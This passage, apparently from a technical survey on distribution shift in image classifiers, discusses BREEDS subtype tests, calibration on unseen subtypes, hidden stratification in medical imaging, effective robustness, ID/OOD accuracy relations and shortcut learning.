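Santurkar and colleagues also tried several training methods that other researchers had developed for damaged or altered images. *Adversarial training* uses images with small changes calculated to mislead the network. *Random erasing* blanks out a block of the image. *Stylised training* uses images with the texture of paintings, which encourages the network to rely on shape.

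Adversarial training and random erasing helped a little. On ENTITY-13, a ResNet-50 with mild adversarial training kept 70 per cent of its accuracy on the new subtypes, compared with 68 per cent for one trained normally. Random erasing raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the test subtypes of LIVING-17 from 58.2 to 59.6 per cent, which is within the margin of error. No method improved relative accuracy by more than a few points.

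Stylised training lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar subtypes. The same ResNet-18 got 44.0 per cent of the LIVING-17 test subtypes right, and retraining the last layer raised this to only 72.7 per cent, compared with 83.4 per cent for ordinary training. Part of this loss is not specific to new subtypes, because accuracy on the training subtypes also fell, by 13 points. But the network also kept a smaller share of its accuracy when tested on the new subtypes. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important cue in these tasks, which is plausible for animals, since two breeds of dog can differ in shape but both have fur. Making a network rely less on texture may therefore improve its accuracy on sketches but reduce it on unfamiliar subtypes such as Dalmatians.

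### What the split controls and what it leaves open

Dog pictures from another collection would differ from the old ones in more than breed. As Torralba and Efros explained, collections also differ in things like views and labelling habits. In BREEDS, both halves come from ImageNet and went through the same process, so these differences can't explain the drop. The split is random, so neither half should be systematically harder than the other.

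Other features of the images still change with the subtype. Photographs of polar bears presumably contain more snow and ice than photographs of sloth bears, so a network that fails on polar bears may have trouble with the white fur, the background or both.

The split also leaves open how far apart the subtypes are. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by replacing the random split with deliberate ones. In an easier version, training and test subtypes have a common parent in the hierarchy, and in a harder version they are as far apart as possible. Accuracy on the training subtypes stayed the same, but accuracy on the test subtypes varied drastically. A score on LIVING-17 is therefore a score for one particular set of distances, and another draw of the same animals could produce a different number. (After the researchers retrained the last layer, accuracy was about the same for all the splits.)

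The distance between training and test subtypes also varies within a single test. In NON-LIVING-26, the training computers include laptops and the test computers include notebooks, which are nearly identical. In ENTITY-30, a network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, and is then tested on acorns, buckeyes and corn, which are fruits botanically but might not be in everyday usage. The training set for "footwear" contains a maillot, which is a swimsuit, and the test set contains knee pads. Errors on such items reflect how the hierarchy was drawn more than how well the network generalizes. These items can't account for most of the drop, since LIVING-17 has few of them and networks still lose 34 points on it, but they are a reason not to expect a perfect score.

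### Confidence on unseen subtypes

A classifier's errors do less harm if it assigns them low probabilities, because a system can then pass doubtful cases to a person. A network's *confidence* in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. The network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on about 80 per cent of the images where its confidence is 80 per cent. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether networks stay calibrated on subtypes they have never seen.

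They used LIVING-17, NON-LIVING-26 and three further splits. The largest, IN-25, has 25 superclasses, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 that appear only in the test. iNat-25 uses 25 biological orders from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and holds out half of its 6,854 species. The fifth split, CIFAR-100, has very small images and served as a check. All the networks in the main comparison started from random weights and learned only the superclass labels.

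To measure calibration, Su and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed the *expected calibration error* (ECE),

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Each cell below gives the figure for training subtypes and then for unseen subtypes, with accuracy and confidence in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

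| Test | Network | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | ResNet-50 | 89.2 / 56.8 | 93.4 / 84.4 | 4.5 / 27.6 |
| LIVING-17 | ViT-B/16 | 79.8 / 42.5 | 91.2 / 82.0 | 11.4 / 39.5 |
| LIVING-17 | ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 / 57.3 | 94.4 / 87.1 | 5.2 / 29.8 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | ResNet-50 | 84.0 / 45.3 | 88.1 / 71.8 | 4.4 / 26.5 |
| IN-25 | ResNet-50 | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 / 21.7 |
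| iNat-25 | ResNet-50 | 76.2 / 63.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 10.3 / 19.3 |

On LIVING-17, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 32 points on unseen subtypes, but its confidence fell by only 9. It misclassified more than four in ten of the unseen animals, with an average confidence of 84 per cent. Of two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T (2022) did about as well as ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16 did worse. The transformer was also much less accurate on the training subtypes, probably because 40,000 images are too few to train one from random weights, so this comparison is a poor guide to transformers trained on more data.

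Su and colleagues then tested whether confidence stays this high whenever accuracy falls. They blurred, darkened and otherwise damaged photographs of the training subtypes until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen subtypes. On LIVING-17, the damage lowered confidence by 19.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the change of subtype. Confidence falls less on unseen subtypes because a clear photograph of a bear of an unseen subtype looks to the network like an ordinary picture of something else.

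The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the network's confidence. When Su and colleagues chose the constant using photographs of training subtypes, the ECE on unseen subtypes of LIVING-17 fell from 27.6 to 19.6, still far above the 2.2 on training subtypes. A larger constant, fitted using labels for the unseen subtypes, removed most of the calibration error on those subtypes but made the network underconfident on training subtypes. Using both constants would require identifying which images show an unseen subtype.

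Standard OOD detection methods were poor at detecting unseen subtypes. A detector based on low confidence, set to flag 5 per cent of images from familiar subtypes, caught only 12 to 16 per cent of those from unseen ones on LIVING-17, NON-LIVING-26 and IN-25. Another detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only to label bears as "bear" maps different types of bear to similar features, so an unseen type that resembles them at all also looks familiar.

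Confidence also became less useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93 per cent of the time on the training subtypes of LIVING-17, but 75 per cent of the time on the unseen subtypes. Temperature scaling shifts the confidence of all answers in the same direction, so it can do little to correct their order.

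### How many subtypes the network has seen

The averages combine very different results for different classes. In IN-25, a ResNet-50 trained on 117 breeds of dog correctly classified 96.0 per cent of pictures of unseen breeds, compared with 98.7 per cent for familiar breeds. It was trained on only three subtypes of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96.0 per cent on familiar subtypes to 5.3 per cent on unseen ones. Some of these errors may be confusions with the separate superclass "cat", but accuracy on bears, which had two training subtypes, also fell from 88.3 per cent to 19.3 per cent. Across the 25 superclasses, overconfidence on unseen subtypes was generally greater for those with fewer training subtypes.

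Classes with more subtypes in this dataset also tend to have more images, so Su and colleagues kept the number of images per class fixed and varied only how many subtypes those images came from. Accuracy on unseen subtypes was 26.1 per cent with one subtype per class and 45.8 per cent with four. Accuracy on familiar subtypes rose less, from 79.8 to 85.8 per cent. Variety itself therefore improves accuracy, at least at these small numbers of subtypes. One likely reason is that with more subtypes in training, a new subtype is more likely to resemble one of them closely. This would also explain the mild drop on iNat-25, where each order has about 137 training species on average.

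### Pretraining and other newer results

As with drawings, pretraining may already have shown a network the subtypes that a test holds out. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30 among ten tests of pretrained networks. Their theory assumes good features, which they say can come from pretraining on unlabelled or weakly labelled images that cover the test distribution. In that case, a network has already seen polar bears and lacks only the information that they count as "bear" in this task. A good score then shows that the network can extend a label to familiar-looking animals, but not that it can recognise an animal it has never encountered.

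Su and colleagues avoided this in a control on IN-25, whose unseen subtypes are not among the thousand ImageNet classes used for pretraining. A pretrained ResNet-50 with frozen features lost 28.0 points of accuracy on unseen subtypes, compared with 30.3 for one trained from random weights. Pretraining helped calibration more, with ECE rising by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. The feature-based detector also began to work, ranking an unseen subtype as more novel than a familiar one 75 per cent of the time. Pretraining on a thousand narrow classes thus seems to give a network features that distinguish one kind of bear from another, but here it did little to help the network classify an unseen kind as a bear.

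Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images of a given class. They added noise to each image, had the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error. On LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30, these classifiers were more accurate on the test subtypes than ordinary networks with equal accuracy on the training subtypes, and the advantage was much larger on ENTITY-30. Li and colleagues took the ordinary networks' scores from the 2020 BREEDS paper, so differences in training may account for part of the advantage.

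### Rare subtypes and hidden failures in medicine

In BREEDS, the network trains on no examples of the test subtypes. With a rare subtype, it trains on a few, so it has some evidence, and a developer can collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight. An image from a new class has no correct label among the network's options. These cases need different tests. For example, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS method to group ImageNet's classes, then varies how often each group occurs. The networks had already trained on every class, so the results concern changed proportions, not unfamiliar subtypes.

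Rare subtypes cause problems in medicine, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call unrecognised subsets of this kind *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Because the subsets are unlabelled, a good average score can hide a failure on one of them.

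Their clearest example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. An existing network detected the condition with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that the network had an 87% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat pneumothorax. He labelled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for the four fifths of cases with a drain and 0.77 for the rest. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

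A network can do badly on a subtype because the subtype is rare, hard to see or poorly labelled. In a set of hip X-rays, a network detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, which were both uncommon and hard to see. In a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the network did worst on degenerative joint disease, even though it was the most common of the three abnormalities examined. The original labels had marked only 60 per cent of those cases as abnormal. Metal hardware was the easiest to detect because it is so visible, although it was present in only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases.

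Later studies found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *AI-Based Approaches for the Identification and Quantification of Traumatic Brain Injury*, a review of work on head scans, reports that networks often miss more of the rarer types of bleeding, notably epidural haemorrhage, even when overall accuracy is high. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

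Networks do not always fail on subtypes. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found that a comprehensively trained chest X-ray network performed well in several clinically important subgroups of pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, which is more dangerous.

A weak subset is hard to find before it does harm. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they may leave out the weak one. They can also inspect the errors, as the radiologist did, but a very rare subtype may produce too few errors to show a pattern. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the information hospitals usually record doesn't always match the groups on which networks fail, so it treats missing records as a separate problem.

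A program can search for subsets by clustering images with similar features. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, chest drains appeared in 84 per cent of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17 per cent of those in the cluster with many errors. The same method found no useful division in the limb X-rays. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni and colleagues (2020) used clusters during training and gave more weight to those where the network did badly. This raised accuracy on the worst subtype by up to 15 points without subtype labels.

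Clustering can only find subsets that the network's features separate. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation that doesn't affect the label. The features may then fail to capture the difference that causes the errors. Similarly, the networks in Su and colleagues' experiments represented unseen bears with the features of familiar animals.

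## How the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is measured

Tests such as BREEDS and iWildCam measure each network's accuracy on familiar (ID) and unfamiliar (OOD) images. To compare how well two networks handle unfamiliar images, a researcher has to combine each network's two accuracies into one number, and the usual ways of doing this can rank the networks differently.

The *absolute gap* is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. *Relative accuracy*, which Santurkar and colleagues used for BREEDS, is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Both measures can make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar images, so its absolute gap is zero and its relative accuracy is 100 per cent.

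*Effective robustness* compares a network with others that have the same ID accuracy. The measure comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A researcher plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for a set of ordinarily trained networks and fits a curve $\beta$, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the difference between its actual and expected OOD accuracy:

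$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

The curve is usually a straight line when accuracy is plotted on a *logit* scale. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent covers much more of the scale than a rise from 50 to 51.

In this invented example with four models, the baseline networks follow the line logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 1.2. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

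| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 51 | 51 | 29 | 64 | 0 |
| B | 76 | 60 | 46 | 16 | 79 | +14 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 50 | +3 |
| D | 95 | 78 | 81 | 17 | 82 | −3 |

Model A does almost exactly as well as its ID accuracy predicts, and B does about 14 points better than its own ID accuracy predicts. B scores better than A on all three measures, but the ranking of the other models depends on the measure. C has a smaller gap than A, even though it misclassifies four out of five unfamiliar images. D has the highest relative accuracy and the lowest effective robustness.

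D is the best model to use on the unfamiliar images because it gets the most of them right. But B is more useful for studying how to make networks transfer better, since D's OOD accuracy is no higher than its accuracy on familiar images would predict.

The same conflict occurs with real networks. Taori and colleagues tested networks on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Of those trained without extra data, the most accurate got 57.8 per cent right and had an effective robustness of 7.5 points, while a less accurate one had an effective robustness of 22.7 points.

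A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the unfamiliar images. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each specially trained network with the same network trained normally, and call the difference in OOD accuracy *relative robustness*. In a test on similar-looking frames from a video, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the unfamiliar frames than a normally trained ResNet-50. Their OOD accuracy was high only compared with what is expected of networks with such low ID accuracy.

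### How closely OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

Effective robustness is only useful if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions, most of them artificial changes such as blur. They fitted the lines to the 78 networks with ordinary training. The line accounted for practically all the variation in OOD accuracy ($r^2$ = 1.00) on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet (0.95), which shows objects in unusual scenes and from unusual angles. It was worse on frames from one video collection (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

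Most networks with special training for robustness stayed close to these lines. Some networks trained on far more data rose slightly above them. One trained on an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, effective robustness reached 29.1 points with extra data and 11.2 with a method that distorts the training images. It seems easier to rise above the line on paintings and cartoons than on new ordinary photographs.

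In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, including much older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They used the *probit* scale, which stretches accuracies much as the logit does. The table shows some of their results. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later reproduction of it.

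| Training images | Test images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, random initial weights | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

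On CIFAR-10, changing the model size, training length or number of training images only moved models along the same line. A network trained on 1 per cent of the images was less accurate on both test sets, by the amounts the line predicts.

On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those with random initial weights, so the effective robustness of a pretrained network there depends on which line the researcher uses as the baseline. (The same question arises for CLIP, which learned from different images than the networks that usually define the baseline.)

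A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that you can use ID accuracy to pick the best of several good networks. If the models range from very poor to excellent, the poor ones alone can make the points look like a line. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Office-Home. One method's accuracy predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.912 because a few networks had accuracy below 40 per cent, but the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.475.

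### Why a line appears, and where it breaks

Classical bounds such as the one by Ben-David and colleagues limit how far apart the two accuracies can be. They give no reason why hundreds of models should lie on one line well below equality. Miller and colleagues propose a simplified setting in which this happens. There are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the features of each class form a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the classifier's ID accuracy is

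$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

In the new distribution, the centres move to $y(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula and applying the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

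The factor $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier and is the slope of the line. The last term differs between classifiers, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed $\theta$, so the term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, leaving a straight line.

This argument holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the change affects a cue that only some of them rely on, such as the background, the last term can be large for those classifiers and small for the rest, and the points scatter. Pretraining can also move a network off the line by giving it information about the change in advance.

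Miller and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the line should hold if the new distribution has the same pattern of variation as the old one, up to a constant factor. Ordinary random noise changes that pattern because it is equally strong in every direction. When they added this noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.44. When they added noise that varied in the same way as the images, it was 0.93.

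The line also did not fit the results on Camelyon17, the tumour slides from different hospitals. Among models with 95 per cent ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging over ten training runs for each model did not remove this spread. Without a reliable baseline, an effective robustness score on Camelyon17 means very little, and a developer who knows only a network's ID accuracy can hardly predict its accuracy at a new hospital.

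### Higher ID accuracy with lower OOD accuracy

The two accuracies can also move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained from different random starting points, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the training images. They used either ordinary training or a method that trains 24 copies of the layer at once and penalises them for relying on the same features.

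For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern was faint with ordinary training, because ID accuracy hardly varied. The method that encourages diversity produced a wider range of classifiers and a much clearer pattern. In some cases, both accuracies rose up to a point, after which out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

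Earlier work had missed this trade-off, including a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that reported none. Teney and colleagues explain why by replotting their own results. When they put all ten networks on one plot and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling patterns disappeared and a vertical line remained, much as in the earlier study. Choosing networks by ID accuracy, as DomainBed does with training-domain validation, also discards the classifiers that would reveal a trade-off.

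They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets. One of the clearest was on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird in training but not in the hardest part of the test. As with colour in Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses the background gets more of the familiar images right and more of the unfamiliar ones wrong. Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where adding a misleading feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

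These results don't contradict the straight lines found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNetV2, and Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception. The main experiment also retrained only the last layer, partly with a method designed to find unusual classifiers, so it gives little evidence of how often ordinary networks show a trade-off. Teney and colleagues accept that they can't estimate how common such cases are. They note that methods using additional knowledge about the task have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their study on Camelyon17, so the trade-off there is avoidable. But their examples show that a developer can't assume, before testing, that better ID accuracy will improve OOD accuracy.

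### Whether a straight line means a weak test

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, offers an explanation for why shortcuts don't spoil the relation more often. It argues that many popular tests change the images without changing shortcuts in a way that hurts the classifier, so they can't show whether a training method removes shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about the paper, gives the example of a classifier that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because the training images show cows in pasture and camels on sand. Testing it on camels on grass would expose the mistake, while testing it on cows in another country's pastures would not.

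Methods such as IRM may have failed to beat ERM on DomainBed partly because most of its collections don't contain the kind of change these methods were designed to handle. Colored MNIST does, but IRM still did no better than ERM there without access to the test domain, so the choice of test can't be the whole explanation.

Whether a test needs such changes depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to know how well a classifier will work on its slides needs to test it on similar slides, whether or not they break a shortcut. A drop in accuracy on such a test is real even if all the networks lie on one line. Networks can lie on a straight line and still rely heavily on shortcuts. If they all rely on the same shortcut to about the same degree, they lose accuracy together and the whole line is lower. The correlation reflects differences between networks, so it can't reveal a weakness they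 share.

A line can also hide failures on some of the images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used OOD test sets for groups of images on which the usual relation fails. They found groups, some containing more than half of the test images, on which networks with higher ID accuracy did worse. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the result is meaningful only if the images in a group have something in common and new networks fail on them too. The researchers describe the groups as semantically coherent. If they are right, a network's overall score can improve while it gets worse on a recognisable kind of image, much as a good average hid the missed cases of collapsed lung.

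### Harder images and biased collection

A drop in accuracy partly reflects how the test was made. Recht and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs they collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. Networks with higher scores on the old test images also had higher scores on the new ones. This would be surprising if the progress had come from fitting the old images too closely, which was a concern because researchers had been choosing networks by their scores on them for years.

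In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the drop to how the new photographs were selected. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones by matching their *selection frequency*, the share of online workers who agree that an image shows its class. They could only estimate this from a small number of workers per image. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet does, so a candidate with a high estimate was more likely to have got it by luck. As a result, the new images had lower true selection frequencies than the old ones, even though the estimates matched. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

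Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This is some evidence that the ImageNetV2 images aren't simply less clear, since less clear images should have made people less accurate too. But perhaps careful people can cope with slightly unclear pictures that networks get wrong, in which case their drop in accuracy is due to both the images and the networks.

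To separate the two influences for CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, which includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, on both CIFAR-10 and its reproduction. The networks had not been trained on either set, so nothing in their training favoured the original images. Their accuracies on the two sets were closer together than those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the reproduction. The drop for networks trained on CIFAR-10 thus seems to come partly from training on one collection and partly from harder images in the reproduction, although people again did about equally well on both sets.

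Researchers sometimes make a test hard on purpose, as with ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The large drop for older networks comes mostly from how the images were chosen, and newer networks closed the gap quickly.

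### Splitting a drop into its causes

With labelled images from both distributions, a researcher can try to separate a change in the images from a change in the labelling rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky describe a method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $r_P(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on image $x$ under the labelling rule of the training distribution $P$, and $r_Q(x)$ the same under the rule of the test distribution $Q$. The method introduces a third distribution, $S$, made up of images that are reasonably common in both. The increase in loss is then a sum of three parts:

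$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

In the middle part, only the labelling rule changes and the images stay the same. The other two parts keep the rule fixed and change the images, the first from typical training images to shared ones and the last from shared ones to typical test images. Suppose a dog classifier has an error rate of 10 per cent on its own collection and 35 per cent on a new one. On the kinds of image that both collections contain, its error rate is 15 per cent with the old collection's labels and 22 per cent with the new one's. Of the 25-point increase, 5 points come from a larger share of difficult but familiar pictures, 7 from different labelling (perhaps of wolf-dog hybrids) and 13 from pictures that are rare or absent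 in training.

Researchers don't have to collect $S$ separately. They train a second classifier on equally many images from each collection to estimate the probability $t(x)$ that an image $x$ comes from the new one. Weighting the old images by $t(x)$ and the new ones by $1 - t(x)$ makes both behave like samples from $S$. This gives a large weight to images that could have come from either collection and almost none to images that obviously came from their own.

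This method works best when the two collections overlap. Liu and He's networks could usually tell which web collection a photograph came from, so even ordinary photo collections may overlap little. Photographs and pencil sketches hardly overlap at all, which makes the middle part impossible to estimate. The method is therefore better suited to images from a new hospital with similar equipment than to a held-out style.

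### Graded changes and model size

Most tests include each change, such as a sketch style, at only one strength. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary the strength gradually. Their 14 changes are eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six kinds of weather, such as snow and fog. For each change and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a small set of extra weights that push the generator's pictures towards, say, "dog in heavy snow". Multiplying these weights by a number from 0 to 2.5 sets the strength. They applied the weights only in the later steps of generation, which keeps the picture's layout roughly the same. Automatic filters then removed pictures that no longer showed the class, leaving 192,168.

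Averaged over the 14 changes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91 per cent with no change to 85 per cent at strength 1.5 and 72 per cent at strength 2.5. Errors increased gradually as the snow got stronger, but many of the errors on cartoons appeared suddenly at around strength 1.5. The ranking of networks also depended on the strength. One transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs on slightly painted pictures and more on heavily painted ones, so a test with only one strength of painting could have ranked it first or last.

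Dünkel and colleagues also tested whether larger networks are more robust. In the DeiT3 family of transformers, larger versions generally lost less accuracy, but they may also have been better on ordinary images. To control for this, the researchers computed the *partial correlation* between size and OOD accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each what ID accuracy predicts. It was −0.358, so at equal ID accuracy, larger DeiT3 networks did slightly worse on the changed images. The researchers attribute the larger versions' advantage to their ID accuracy.

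That conclusion is based on one model family in five sizes, and it may depend on which images are used to measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In the same paper, the smallest and largest DeiT3 models both classify 92 per cent of the unchanged generated pictures correctly, but with the change at full strength, the smallest gets 77 per cent right and the largest 81. Against that baseline, size seems to help a little.

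Dünkel and colleagues warn that the generator may change other things along with the style or the weather, and that networks may react to generated images differently from real ones. Photographs of real weather are no easier to interpret. A ResNet-50 lost more accuracy on a collection of them than on the generated images. The researchers suspect this is partly because the real photographs also differ in things like size and quality.

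### Estimating accuracy without labels

All these measures require labelled images from the new distribution, which a hospital may not have when it installs a classifier. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods that try to predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled images, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. Some methods use the network's confidence, and one checks how often different networks agree. They counted a method as effective on a test set if its ranking of the models correlated with the true ranking at above 0.7.

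Nine of the ten methods were effective on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, five on PACS, two on DomainNet and none on iWildCam or TerraIncognita. The method based on agreement had a rank correlation of 0.909 on PACS and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank the worse networks higher. Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence explains some of the failures. In one set of portraits, most of the blond people in the training images were women, and networks tended to be confident that blond men were not blond.

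## How training selects the cues a classifier relies on

A *cue* is a property of an image that helps predict its label, such as the outline of a dog, the texture of its fur or the lawn behind it. Several cues often predict the label well in the training images, so a network can fit those images by relying on any of them. Which cue it relies on matters when the images change. A network that relies on outlines may still recognise a poodle in a pencil drawing, but one that relies on fur texture probably won't.

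A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the test conditions of interest, and *shortcut learning* means learning to rely on one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) repeats a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by learning to find the arrows, but only learning chess helps in a game without arrows.

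Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the test. Texture may be a shortcut when a classifier is tested on sketches but not when it is tested on new breeds of dog, as the effect of stylised training in BREEDS suggested.

### Images whose shape and texture disagree

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs) classify an image by shape or by texture when the two indicate different classes. CNNs, such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

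People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. A substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

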